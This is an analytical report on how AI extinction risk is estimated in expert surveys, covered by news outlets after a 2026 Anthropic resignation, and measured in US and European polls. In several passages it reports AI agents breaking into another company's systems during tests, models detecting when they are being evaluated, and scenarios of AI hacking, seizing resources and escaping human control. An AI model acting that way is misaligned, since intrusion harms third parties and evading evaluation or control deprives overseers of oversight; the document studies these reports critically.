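Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against past outcomes, the way people can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days when she predicts a 10% chance of rain, because extinction has never happened. The AI Impacts survey is therefore strong evidence of what researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. In a passage about the 2023 survey quoted by Gizmodo, Grace and her colleagues warned readers not to treat the forecasts as "a reliable guide to objective truth", though they thought researchers were well placed to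 make educated guesses.

How a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These respondents put the chance of extinction nearly a million times lower than others did. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

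Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would probably have typed 0% or 1% in her survey, not 5%. She also notes that nobody seems to have replicated the finding. Her reply counts against the theory that people typed the wrong number, but it is less convincing if they had no settled estimate and the examples helped them form one.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for asking about extinction in a way that favours alarming answers. However, half the respondents in 2023 had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

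Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, draws a different conclusion from the 2024 results. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of humanity losing its future at 1% or less, the middle answer was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He argues that people can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts "can't agree on anything". He is right that there is no consensus on the number, but about three quarters of the researchers put the chance at 1% or higher, which would be alarming for a loss that severe. Grace told *New Scientist* that the general belief that the risk isn't minuscule was "much more telling than the exact percentage".

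She also argues that governments can't avoid estimates, because any decision to speed up or restrict AI relies on a guess about how large the danger is, even if nobody writes down a number. In her view, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

This is a good reason to ask researchers, even if their exact figures can't be trusted. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. Researchers who put the risk at 1% and at 25% should both support it. They should disagree about a more drastic measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%, and the survey is too unreliable to settle the matter. It therefore gives much stronger support to modest precautions, such as more safety research, than to a long halt to AI development.

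### Experts and the public

Experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, even though many of them think it could end in catastrophe. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Pew collected the answers between August and October 2024 and published the results in April 2025. The question was about AI's overall effect, not about when AGI would arrive or whether it would endanger humanity, so the gap doesn't show that the public is more afraid of AGI than experts are.

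The gap was much smaller in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, where 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. Nearly all the difference between the surveys comes from the public's answers. The institute's participants may be unusual, since they agreed to answer long questionnaires about the future of AI.

The public also expects slower progress in AI than experts do. In the same survey, the median member of the public thought AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, while the median expert said 2030. So the public's pessimism does not seem to come from overestimating what AI will soon be able to do. The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI's effects on people. For example, 58.3% of experts think AI will make people better at difficult decisions, but only 36.9% of the public agree. However, about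 two thirds of each group expect AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

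## How news organisations report the warnings

Few people will read a survey of AI researchers or all of Coxon's resignation thread, so the public learns about the warnings mostly from journalists, who decide which ones to report, whom to ask about them and what to leave out. Critics say that journalists give extinction far too much space and treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on its dangers. Researchers can check the first complaint by measuring how much of the coverage is about extinction.

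### What the counts show

In a content analysis, researchers collect a sample of articles, define categories, and assign each article to those it fits. They test the coding on a small sample by comparing two people's answers, or software's answers with a person's. The categories limit what they can find. For example, they can't report how often journalists wrote about extinction unless it has its own category.

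In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in six countries. They searched a database of online news for 40 AI-related keywords in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Filtering out aggregators and press releases left 178,172 links, but they could download only 31,252 articles because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise the harms in them, which gave 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. They then used GPT-4o to put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

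To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers classified 300 harms by hand. The model did well, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. For comparison, if 60 harms concerned misinformation and a model gave that label to 50 harms, 40 of them correctly, 80% of its misinformation labels would be right. It would find 67% of the misinformation harms, and its F1 would be about 0.73.

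The table gives the share of articles that mention each of the five most common kinds of harm, out of all the articles that mention any harm.

| Kind of harm | United States | Highest of the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37.3% | South Africa, 44.6% |
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks | 31.1% | Australia, 38.6% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | Israel, 25.9% |
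| Failures, limitations and dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 20.0% | Israel, 21.4% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | Australia, 21.9% |

Privacy came sixth. Over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency came last, at 9.3% across all six countries. Coverage differed between countries by more than chance would explain in every category except privacy. India had the least coverage of discrimination (15.5%), and Israel had the least of economic and environmental harm (25.1%).

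Extinction falls mainly into the category of failures and dangerous capabilities, which also includes chatbots that make things up and guardrails that break easily. So the share of American articles that mention an AI escaping control and killing people is probably well below 20%. That figure isn't a strict ceiling, because a story about terrorists using AI to design a deadly virus would count as malicious use. Only about 40% of the articles in the whole sample mention any harm. If the same is true of the American articles, about 8% of them (20% of 40%) mention any failure or dangerous capability.

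Extinction therefore did not dominate coverage between 2022 and late 2024, even though the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk both came out in that period. Journalists wrote much more about jobs, inequality and crime. However, the sample leaves out most paywalled articles, and it gives a front-page headline about human extinction the same weight as one sentence near the bottom of a story about chatbots.

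Allaham and colleagues also compared 7,893 American articles by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets, and discrimination in 36.1%, compared with 24.9%. Right-wing outlets mentioned economic and environmental harm less often, in 25.7% of articles compared with 36.7%.

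The figures for discrimination are misleading without examples because the coding put opposite concerns in the same category. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. The category for failures of AI systems also combined different concerns. Left-wing outlets stressed weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets stressed that AI might annihilate humankind or escape control. These examples don't show how common each concern was, and the right-wing group contains only about 460 articles.

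Earlier researchers mostly studied other questions. According to Allaham and colleagues, a 2025 comparison of twelve countries by Ittefaq and colleagues mapped the themes and tone of AI coverage. Roe and Perkins examined British headlines in 2023 and found no strong political polarisation. In 2018, Brennen found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found AGI "almost absent" from the empirical ones. About eight of the 251 studies analysed news media.

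Coverage may have been different in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) claims that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story of AI doom. This is a columnist's impression, not a count, but it could be right without contradicting the earlier figures. Suppose extinction appears in 5% of AI articles in an ordinary week and in 60% during two weeks when journalists publish three times as many AI articles as usual. Over the whole year it would still appear in only about 11% of AI articles, but anyone who followed the news in those two weeks would reasonably feel that the topic was everywhere.

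### One resignation, four accounts

Coxon's thread of 8 September drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. By the next morning, VandeHei and Allen (2026) had called him and Hubinger "insiders" in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, although Coxon had just left the company.

Four longer accounts followed, and they portray the man very differently. The Associated Press (AP) distributed a news story, which ABC News published on 14 September and The Korea Times published as *AI industry debate* (2026). The science writer Philip Ball wrote an essay for Prospect, and Bremmer wrote his column for GZERO Media. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), a technology writer's newsletter, is the angriest of the four.

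| Account | Headline or opening | Description of Coxon | Main voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, on ABC News | "New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate" | Apparently one of "two former Anthropic safety researchers" | Amodei, company disclosures, Turing and Wiener |
| Ball, in Prospect | Opens with how odd it is that a junior researcher set off the debate | "junior researcher" | Academic critics, set against Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton |
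| Bremmer, in GZERO Media | Opens with Coxon sending the internet "into a firestorm" | "Anthropic engineer" | AI executives, Coxon and Trump |
| Bode | "AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control" | A 27-year-old employed "for all of four months" | Mostly his own argument |

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Bremmer doesn't mention this, and Bode does but leaves out that Coxon had spent a total of three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both facts belong in a report because they bear on different claims. Four months is long enough to hear what colleagues say about extinction, but it may be too short to learn how a company makes its most important decisions. Leaving so soon also cost Coxon money, because employees had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, he told Axios.

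Mint also reports that Coxon said in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. This deserved far more attention than his age. In his thread, he wrote without qualification that neither company "is acting responsibly". He seems to have been objecting to entering the race at all, but many readers will have taken him to mean that he had watched Anthropic do something reckless.

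Hubinger's rank changes even more from one account to the next. The news agency AFP calls him a "safety executive" in a report that The New Indian Express ran as *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Bremmer calls him Anthropic's "Alignment Science Lead", and Ball suggests that he and Coxon might be "mere foot soldiers". Hubinger leads a team, so "executive" slightly overstates his rank and "foot soldier" understates it. A writer has an obvious reason to exaggerate or play down his rank, depending on whether they want readers to take the warning seriously.

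AP's phrase "two former Anthropic safety researchers" is wrong if it refers to Coxon and Hubinger. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal, whose text appears in Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, calls him "a current Anthropic employee", and *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) also describes him as current staff. Coxon had worked on making models more capable, not on safety. AP may have meant somebody else, since Bode links to an NBC News report about two researchers who left Anthropic and Google over safety, which could explain "former".

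Readers who think Hubinger had already left Anthropic will underestimate the risk he took in criticising the company publicly while it could still dismiss him. They will also think that Anthropic had lost two of its safety researchers. The Korea Times printed the same mistaken sentence, as happens when many outlets publish one agency's text.

Some accounts also changed what the two men had claimed. GZERO Media gives Hubinger's estimate as "somewhere around" 10%, but he had written more than 10%. Bode writes that Coxon believes software could soon gain "full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity, and that Hubinger fears software will become sentient. Neither man mentioned awareness or sentience in the posts that Hindustan Times quotes at length. Coxon wrote about systems that can "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, and he came closest to mentioning awareness when he asked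 whether researchers understood such a system's "mind". Bode then objects that there is no evidence of software gaining human awareness, which may be true but doesn't address what Coxon wrote.

The accounts also differ on the break-ins that AI models carried out during tests that summer. AP describes them and adds that people had disabled some of the guardrails. According to The Korea Times, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. This context is useful because readers learn both that something happened and how far it is from a catastrophe.

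Bremmer leaves out the test incidents and lists cases in which people misused Anthropic's AI, including Iranian attacks on American ships and Chinese surveillance of Uyghurs. These cases are serious, but Coxon and Hubinger were mainly worried about AI that acts against people's wishes, so the cases are not evidence for or against what they said. Bremmer does identify a real weakness in Coxon's argument. When an interviewer pressed Coxon to explain how AI would end humanity, he suggested a new virus or a "hacking spree" against critical infrastructure, but a hacking spree would fall far short of causing extinction.

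Bode dismisses the incidents as cases of hacking software doing what people had programmed it to do. The Los Angeles Times similarly argues that people still controlled the systems but had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Both are right that people set up the tests, but OpenAI did not tell its agents to break into Hugging Face, and a company can fail to control its software through carelessness.

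### Who counts as an expert

Ball complains in Prospect that journalists quoted Coxon and Hubinger at length but asked remarkably little about where their claims came from. He writes that journalists assumed that, because these people make the technology, "surely they know best". His example is an interview on the BBC's Newsnight, where Hinton said a greater than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

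The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She says they are credulous towards people in the industry, whether those people predict wonders or disaster, and either ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". A critic in that position can answer the industry's questions, such as whether the chance of extinction is 10%, but can't raise others, such as who profits from data centres or who will lose work. Bender wants journalists to consult many kinds of experts.

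In March 2025, columns by Klein and Roose urged people outside the industry to take AGI seriously. The technology journalist Casey Newton and *The New Yorker*'s Joshua Rothman did the same around that time. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the critic Max Read responded that journalists had not been underestimating AI. He called the best-known technology columnists at the biggest newspapers "unquestionably non-skeptics" and said *The New York Times* had been "a huge driver" of the latest wave of hype. He suspected that columnists feel surrounded by sceptics because so many people shout at them on social media.

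Read distinguishes doubts that columnists tend to group together. Some journalists doubt that the technology works as promised, and others accept that it works but doubt that anyone will make money from it. Writers and illustrators may oppose it because it threatens their living, whether or not they doubt its abilities. A reporter who treats all of these people as one group of sceptics will misunderstand most of them.

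Read's main objection is to the word AGI. Without an agreed threshold for it, he says, readers picture Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch. He also says that journalists who announce that AGI is coming help AI companies raise money, and critics make the same accusation about the companies' own warnings. Read would drop the term but keep reporting that AI is powerful and already changing business and politics. He concedes that people in the industry do talk about AGI, but thinks journalists should keep some distance from how the industry describes itself.

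Events since then have supported both Roose, who predicted that a company would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 to have built AGI, and Read, who predicted that such an announcement would settle nothing. By September 2026 Bremmer was writing in GZERO Media that OpenAI had tried to make that claim. He rejected it and quoted Altman calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Klein's forecast of two to three years does not run out until March 2028.

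Journalists can reasonably reply to Ball and Bender that insiders know things nobody else does. The public learned from OpenAI that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from AI doing its own research as low, but IBTimes Australia reports that the company was "less confident" in that judgement than before. A newspaper that ignored such information because it came from the industry would fail its readers, and would look much worse if an accident followed.

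Bode's objection that the researchers lack "the experience, wisdom, or credentials" is also too broad, because a junior employee can accurately report what senior colleagues say in private. Samuel Marks says senior employees at Anthropic are more worried, so a reporter who insisted on senior sources would have heard a graver warning.

Reporters could settle much of this dispute by asking what each person was able to observe. Coxon is a good witness to his colleagues' fear because he heard them express it. His claim that the companies are acting irresponsibly is a judgement, which outside evaluators and former managers could help assess. He has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a superintelligence, and neither do most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

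Journalists can be as credulous towards sceptics as towards insiders. The Los Angeles Times relies on Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that each would require human action and face severe obstacles. They know far more about such weapons than Coxon does, but they also wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". The newspaper nevertheless tells its readers flatly that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind.

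### What a careful report would contain

The mistakes in the Coxon coverage suggest what reporters should include. They should give each speaker's job, length of service, current employer and any money the speaker stands to gain or lose. They should quote a probability exactly, with its time limit, and say whether it was calculated or is a personal estimate. They should also report what the speaker thinks of today's models, because Coxon and Hubinger both thought the present danger of extinction low or absent, and readers can't tell that from a headline about AI killing everyone. If they mention recent accidents, as they should, they should also describe the conditions under which those accidents happened.

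Much of this came out only in the days after the resignation, when Coxon gave interviews, so the first reports could not have included it. A reporter writing a week later could have produced something like this:

> Jacob Coxon, who trained AI models for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic last Tuesday after four months there. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. That is his personal estimate, and he published no calculation for it. Coxon says today's models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger calls the risk from them low. Both fear a future system that improves itself. Coxon says he did not see Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expects competition to make companies do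 so. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test for which people had disabled some safeguards. An international panel of experts finds early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but not at a level that would let it escape.

This takes fewer than 200 words, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave out the qualifications. The rest of the article could quote people who know about the parts of the claim that Coxon doesn't, such as an outside evaluator who has tested the models or a specialist in pandemics.

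## What opinion polls show

About half of Americans had already been more concerned than excited about AI for three years when warnings about it filled the news in September 2026. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

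Nearly all of the rise in concern happened within eight months, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% at the beginning of August 2023, and the figure has hardly changed since. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks before the December poll. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the Statement on AI Risk all came between the two polls. People may have been reacting to ChatGPT, to the warnings or to both, and the polls don't show which. A change in wording doesn't explain the rise. Only the 2021 question begins with a definition and mentions "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Pew Research Center, 2026), and concern was just one point higher in the next poll, which left both out.

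The steady total since 2023 hides opposite changes among younger and older people.

| Age | More concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern about AI has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. In June 2026, 73% of young adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. Their growing concern may therefore have more to do with jobs than with AI escaping control.

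Other pollsters also found that opinion shifted before September, though at different times. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gallup (2026), which polled in May, found that attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

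If the September warnings had turned many people against AI, Quinnipiac's figure should have risen. But Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and someone could come to fear a future superintelligence without expecting today's chatbots to harm them.

### After the September warnings

In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

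In a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research carried out between 24 and 28 September, 64% said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

The public had given almost the same answer seven months earlier, so this result may not be a response to the warnings. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% chose "not sure". Without the "not sure" option, some of that 16% would probably have said "too quickly", so the February figure may understate how many already thought so. A May poll by *The Economist* and YouGov put the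 share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The published margin of error of 3 points applies to a single percentage from one poll. The margin for a change between two polls is larger because chance affects both, so the 3-point rise falls within it.

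The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had the same number, the 95% margin on the change is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or about 3.8 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven, so the increase may be noise. The Straits Times doesn't give the size of the August sample, but it would have to be very large to alter this conclusion. A three-point rise would exceed its margin only if Ipsos had questioned more than about 4,800 people in August. Even if the August figure were known perfectly, the margin would still be 2.7 points because of the September sample. Both percentages are also rounded, so the measured rise could have been as small as two points.

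*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a poll for Politico, conducted between 13 and 15 September, in which only 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but this goes too far, because people who didn't call the warnings a stunt may have had no opinion.

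Americans also distrust the people who give the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, large majorities thought these companies were promoting AI to gain power for themselves and to replace workers, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). People can distrust an executive and still believe his warning that his product is dangerous, especially if they doubt that he will handle the danger well.

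### How the choice of answers changes the result

Four polls from September 2026 asked about the pace of AI development, and their headline figures range from 30% to 64%.

| Poll | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down would be good or bad, or not sure | 55%, 13%, and 32% unsure or no answer |
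| Politico | Pause development or continue it, or don't know | 48%, 31%, 22% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Nearly a third of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll gave no opinion, so its 55% doesn't necessarily show weaker support for a slowdown than AP-NORC's 64%. Among those who gave an opinion, 81% thought slowing down would be good. The polls also asked different questions, and a person can think that AI is moving too fast but doubt that a slowdown would help, for instance because other countries might carry on.

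Politico's poll did not offer a slower pace as an option, so respondents who wanted one had to choose between a pause and full speed. When Quinnipiac offered "slow down", it was the most popular answer, and only 30% wanted to stop. Many of the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports the same preference for slowing over stopping in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults conducted between 16 and 18 September.

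Most people in the CBS poll also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The two wishes are compatible if China slows down as well, or if the American lead is large enough to allow a delay. Otherwise they conflict, and when pollsters ask people to choose, most choose safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an even larger majority in a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025, long before the summer's accidents. Eight in ten favored a careful approach, and two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

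These majorities are probably inflated, because hardly anyone likes to reject "safely and responsibly", and neither question specifies how much of its lead America would lose. Quinnipiac's question is better because it includes a drawback. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. A pollster could test support for a slowdown properly by asking whether people would still want one if it let China take the lead for a year.

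Offering a middle answer can change a poll's result as much as the wording of the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in all of them, but the positive share varies widely. In June, when Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37% chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults offered no middle answer, and 42% called AI good for society while 57% called it bad (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

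When people could choose Pew's middle answer, 52% were negative about AI and 9% were positive. On the question without a middle answer, 57% were negative and 42% were positive. If the two questions measured the same opinion, most people who choose Pew's middle answer would call AI good if they had to pick a side. This is a rough inference because the questions aren't identical. Still, the Pew figures make the public sound far more hostile to AI, although both results could describe the same people.

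How pollsters find respondents also affects the results. Roser compares only surveys that recruited people at random, and leaves out panels that anyone can join. He cites a poll of one such open panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. People who answer carelessly or as a joke can greatly inflate a rare answer, but they have much less effect on an answer that half the population gives. YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, so its figures on whether AI is moving too fast are more reliable than its figures on any extreme opinion would be.

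### How many people fear extinction

Two polls conducted within about a month of each other found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival and that 33% saw a high risk of extinction, respectively. The figures differ mostly because different answers were counted as fear.

| Poll | Subject of the question | With milder answers | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
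| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | 37% a significant risk or almost certain |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction from AI | — | 33% a high risk |

The figures agree much better when the milder answers are left out. Roughly a third of Americans seem to think the danger is serious, and perhaps another third are uneasy about it. News reports mostly combined the two groups. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), for example, says that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, including the 26% who chose "moderate". Someone without a settled opinion may well choose "moderate" because it sounds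 like a safe answer.

Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with. The pollster asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly be somewhat concerned. The 73% is a share of people, so it can't be compared with the 10% probability that the median AI researcher gave in the AI Impacts survey.

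Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the full answers to Politico's question, including the 17% who said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the 22% who saw a very small risk or none, and the 15% who didn't know. It is hard to believe that about one American in six expects AI to destroy humanity, and careless respondents can inflate extreme answers like this one.

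Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might wipe out humanity. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, YouGov asked 1,989 people, and the share was 43%. At the end of 2024 it was 36%, in a survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes. The seven-point fall from November 2023 is about twice the margin of error for that change, so fear of extinction did decline for a while.

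In September 2026, liberals and conservatives were newly split in their concern about AI ending humanity. The share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Fear of extinction was high just after the warnings of spring 2023, fell as the warnings faded from the news, and was high again among liberals in September 2026. This pattern fits the idea that warnings raise concern for a while, but doesn't prove it. AI models also improved greatly over those years, and liberals had political reasons to become more suspicious of an industry that Trump supports.

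People may also say they are concerned only because a pollster has asked. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check an earlier YouGov result. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in general. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Asking how likely extinction was within a set period drew much less alarm than YouGov's question about concern, although the two polls were less than two weeks apart.

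### Parties and countries

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In June, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited. In the AP-NORC poll in September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

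One explanation is that Republicans followed Trump, who called the fears a hoax on 14 September. But the June question was about feelings and the later ones were about speed and extinction, so comparing the answers can't show whether the gap grew over the summer. YouGov's repeated question is better evidence that the two sides have moved apart, at least since 2023.

Republican voters are much more cautious about AI than the president. Among them, 54% think the federal government isn't doing enough to regulate it, compared with 80% of Democrats. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in Politico's poll, 44% of 2024 Trump voters wanted to pause development and 40% wanted to continue. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. The Trump voters were more united about foreign rivals. Nearly half thought the United States must not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking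 risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

Public First, the firm that ran this poll for Politico, also questioned more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. In each of the six countries, 45% to 51% of respondents thought AI was advanced enough for now and wanted a pause, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

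Americans were near the top of that range and were the least likely to call the risk very small or nonexistent. Among them, 17% thought humanity's destruction almost certain, compared with an average of about 11% in the other five countries (12% across all six). Support for a pause hardly differs between the countries, even though most of the leading AI companies are American and people elsewhere gain less from an American lead.

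### Worry, priorities and votes

Americans consider extinction less likely than most other harms from AI. In the October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Far more also expect AI to harm privacy, with 71% of adults telling Pew in February that it would make their personal information less secure.

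More Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Coxon and Hubinger were mainly warning about autonomous AI, so many Americans share their alarm but for a different reason.

Americans are less likely to name AI as a probable cause of human extinction than older threats. When YouGov asked them in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

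These rankings mostly measure what people think is likely, which can differ from what they want the government to work on, since people may give priority to an unlikely harm if it would be severe. When AP-NORC asked about priorities directly, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Preventing loss of control is therefore near the top of what people want from the government, even though extinction is near the bottom of what they think will probably happen. However, "human control" is a broad phrase that could mean anything from preventing a takeover by a superintelligence to having a doctor check a diagnosis.

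AP-NORC compared these goals only with one another, so its results can't show how AI ranks against prices, health care or immigration. But according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, two weeks before the November vote AI and data centres had become important topics in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the administration.

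Much of this concerned data centres. In the October poll, 66% of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. A person may oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without having any opinion about AGI, so not all of these opponents necessarily support pacing.

Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In October the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, but about half of Americans trusted neither party. The Democrats' victory in November is therefore weak evidence that voters wanted slower AI.

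A candidate who sides with the majority can also lose votes overall if the minority cares more about the issue. Suppose 64% of voters think AI is moving too fast and 8% think it is too slow, as in the AP-NORC poll. If one in fifty of the first group and one in four of the second would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who promises a slowdown gains 1.3% of the electorate and loses 2%. In practice, strong feelings are more common on the worried side, since 17% of Americans call AI extremely bad for society and only 2% call it extremely good. A promise to slow AI down would therefore probably win more votes than it lost, unless the few enthusiasts were far more willing to switch.

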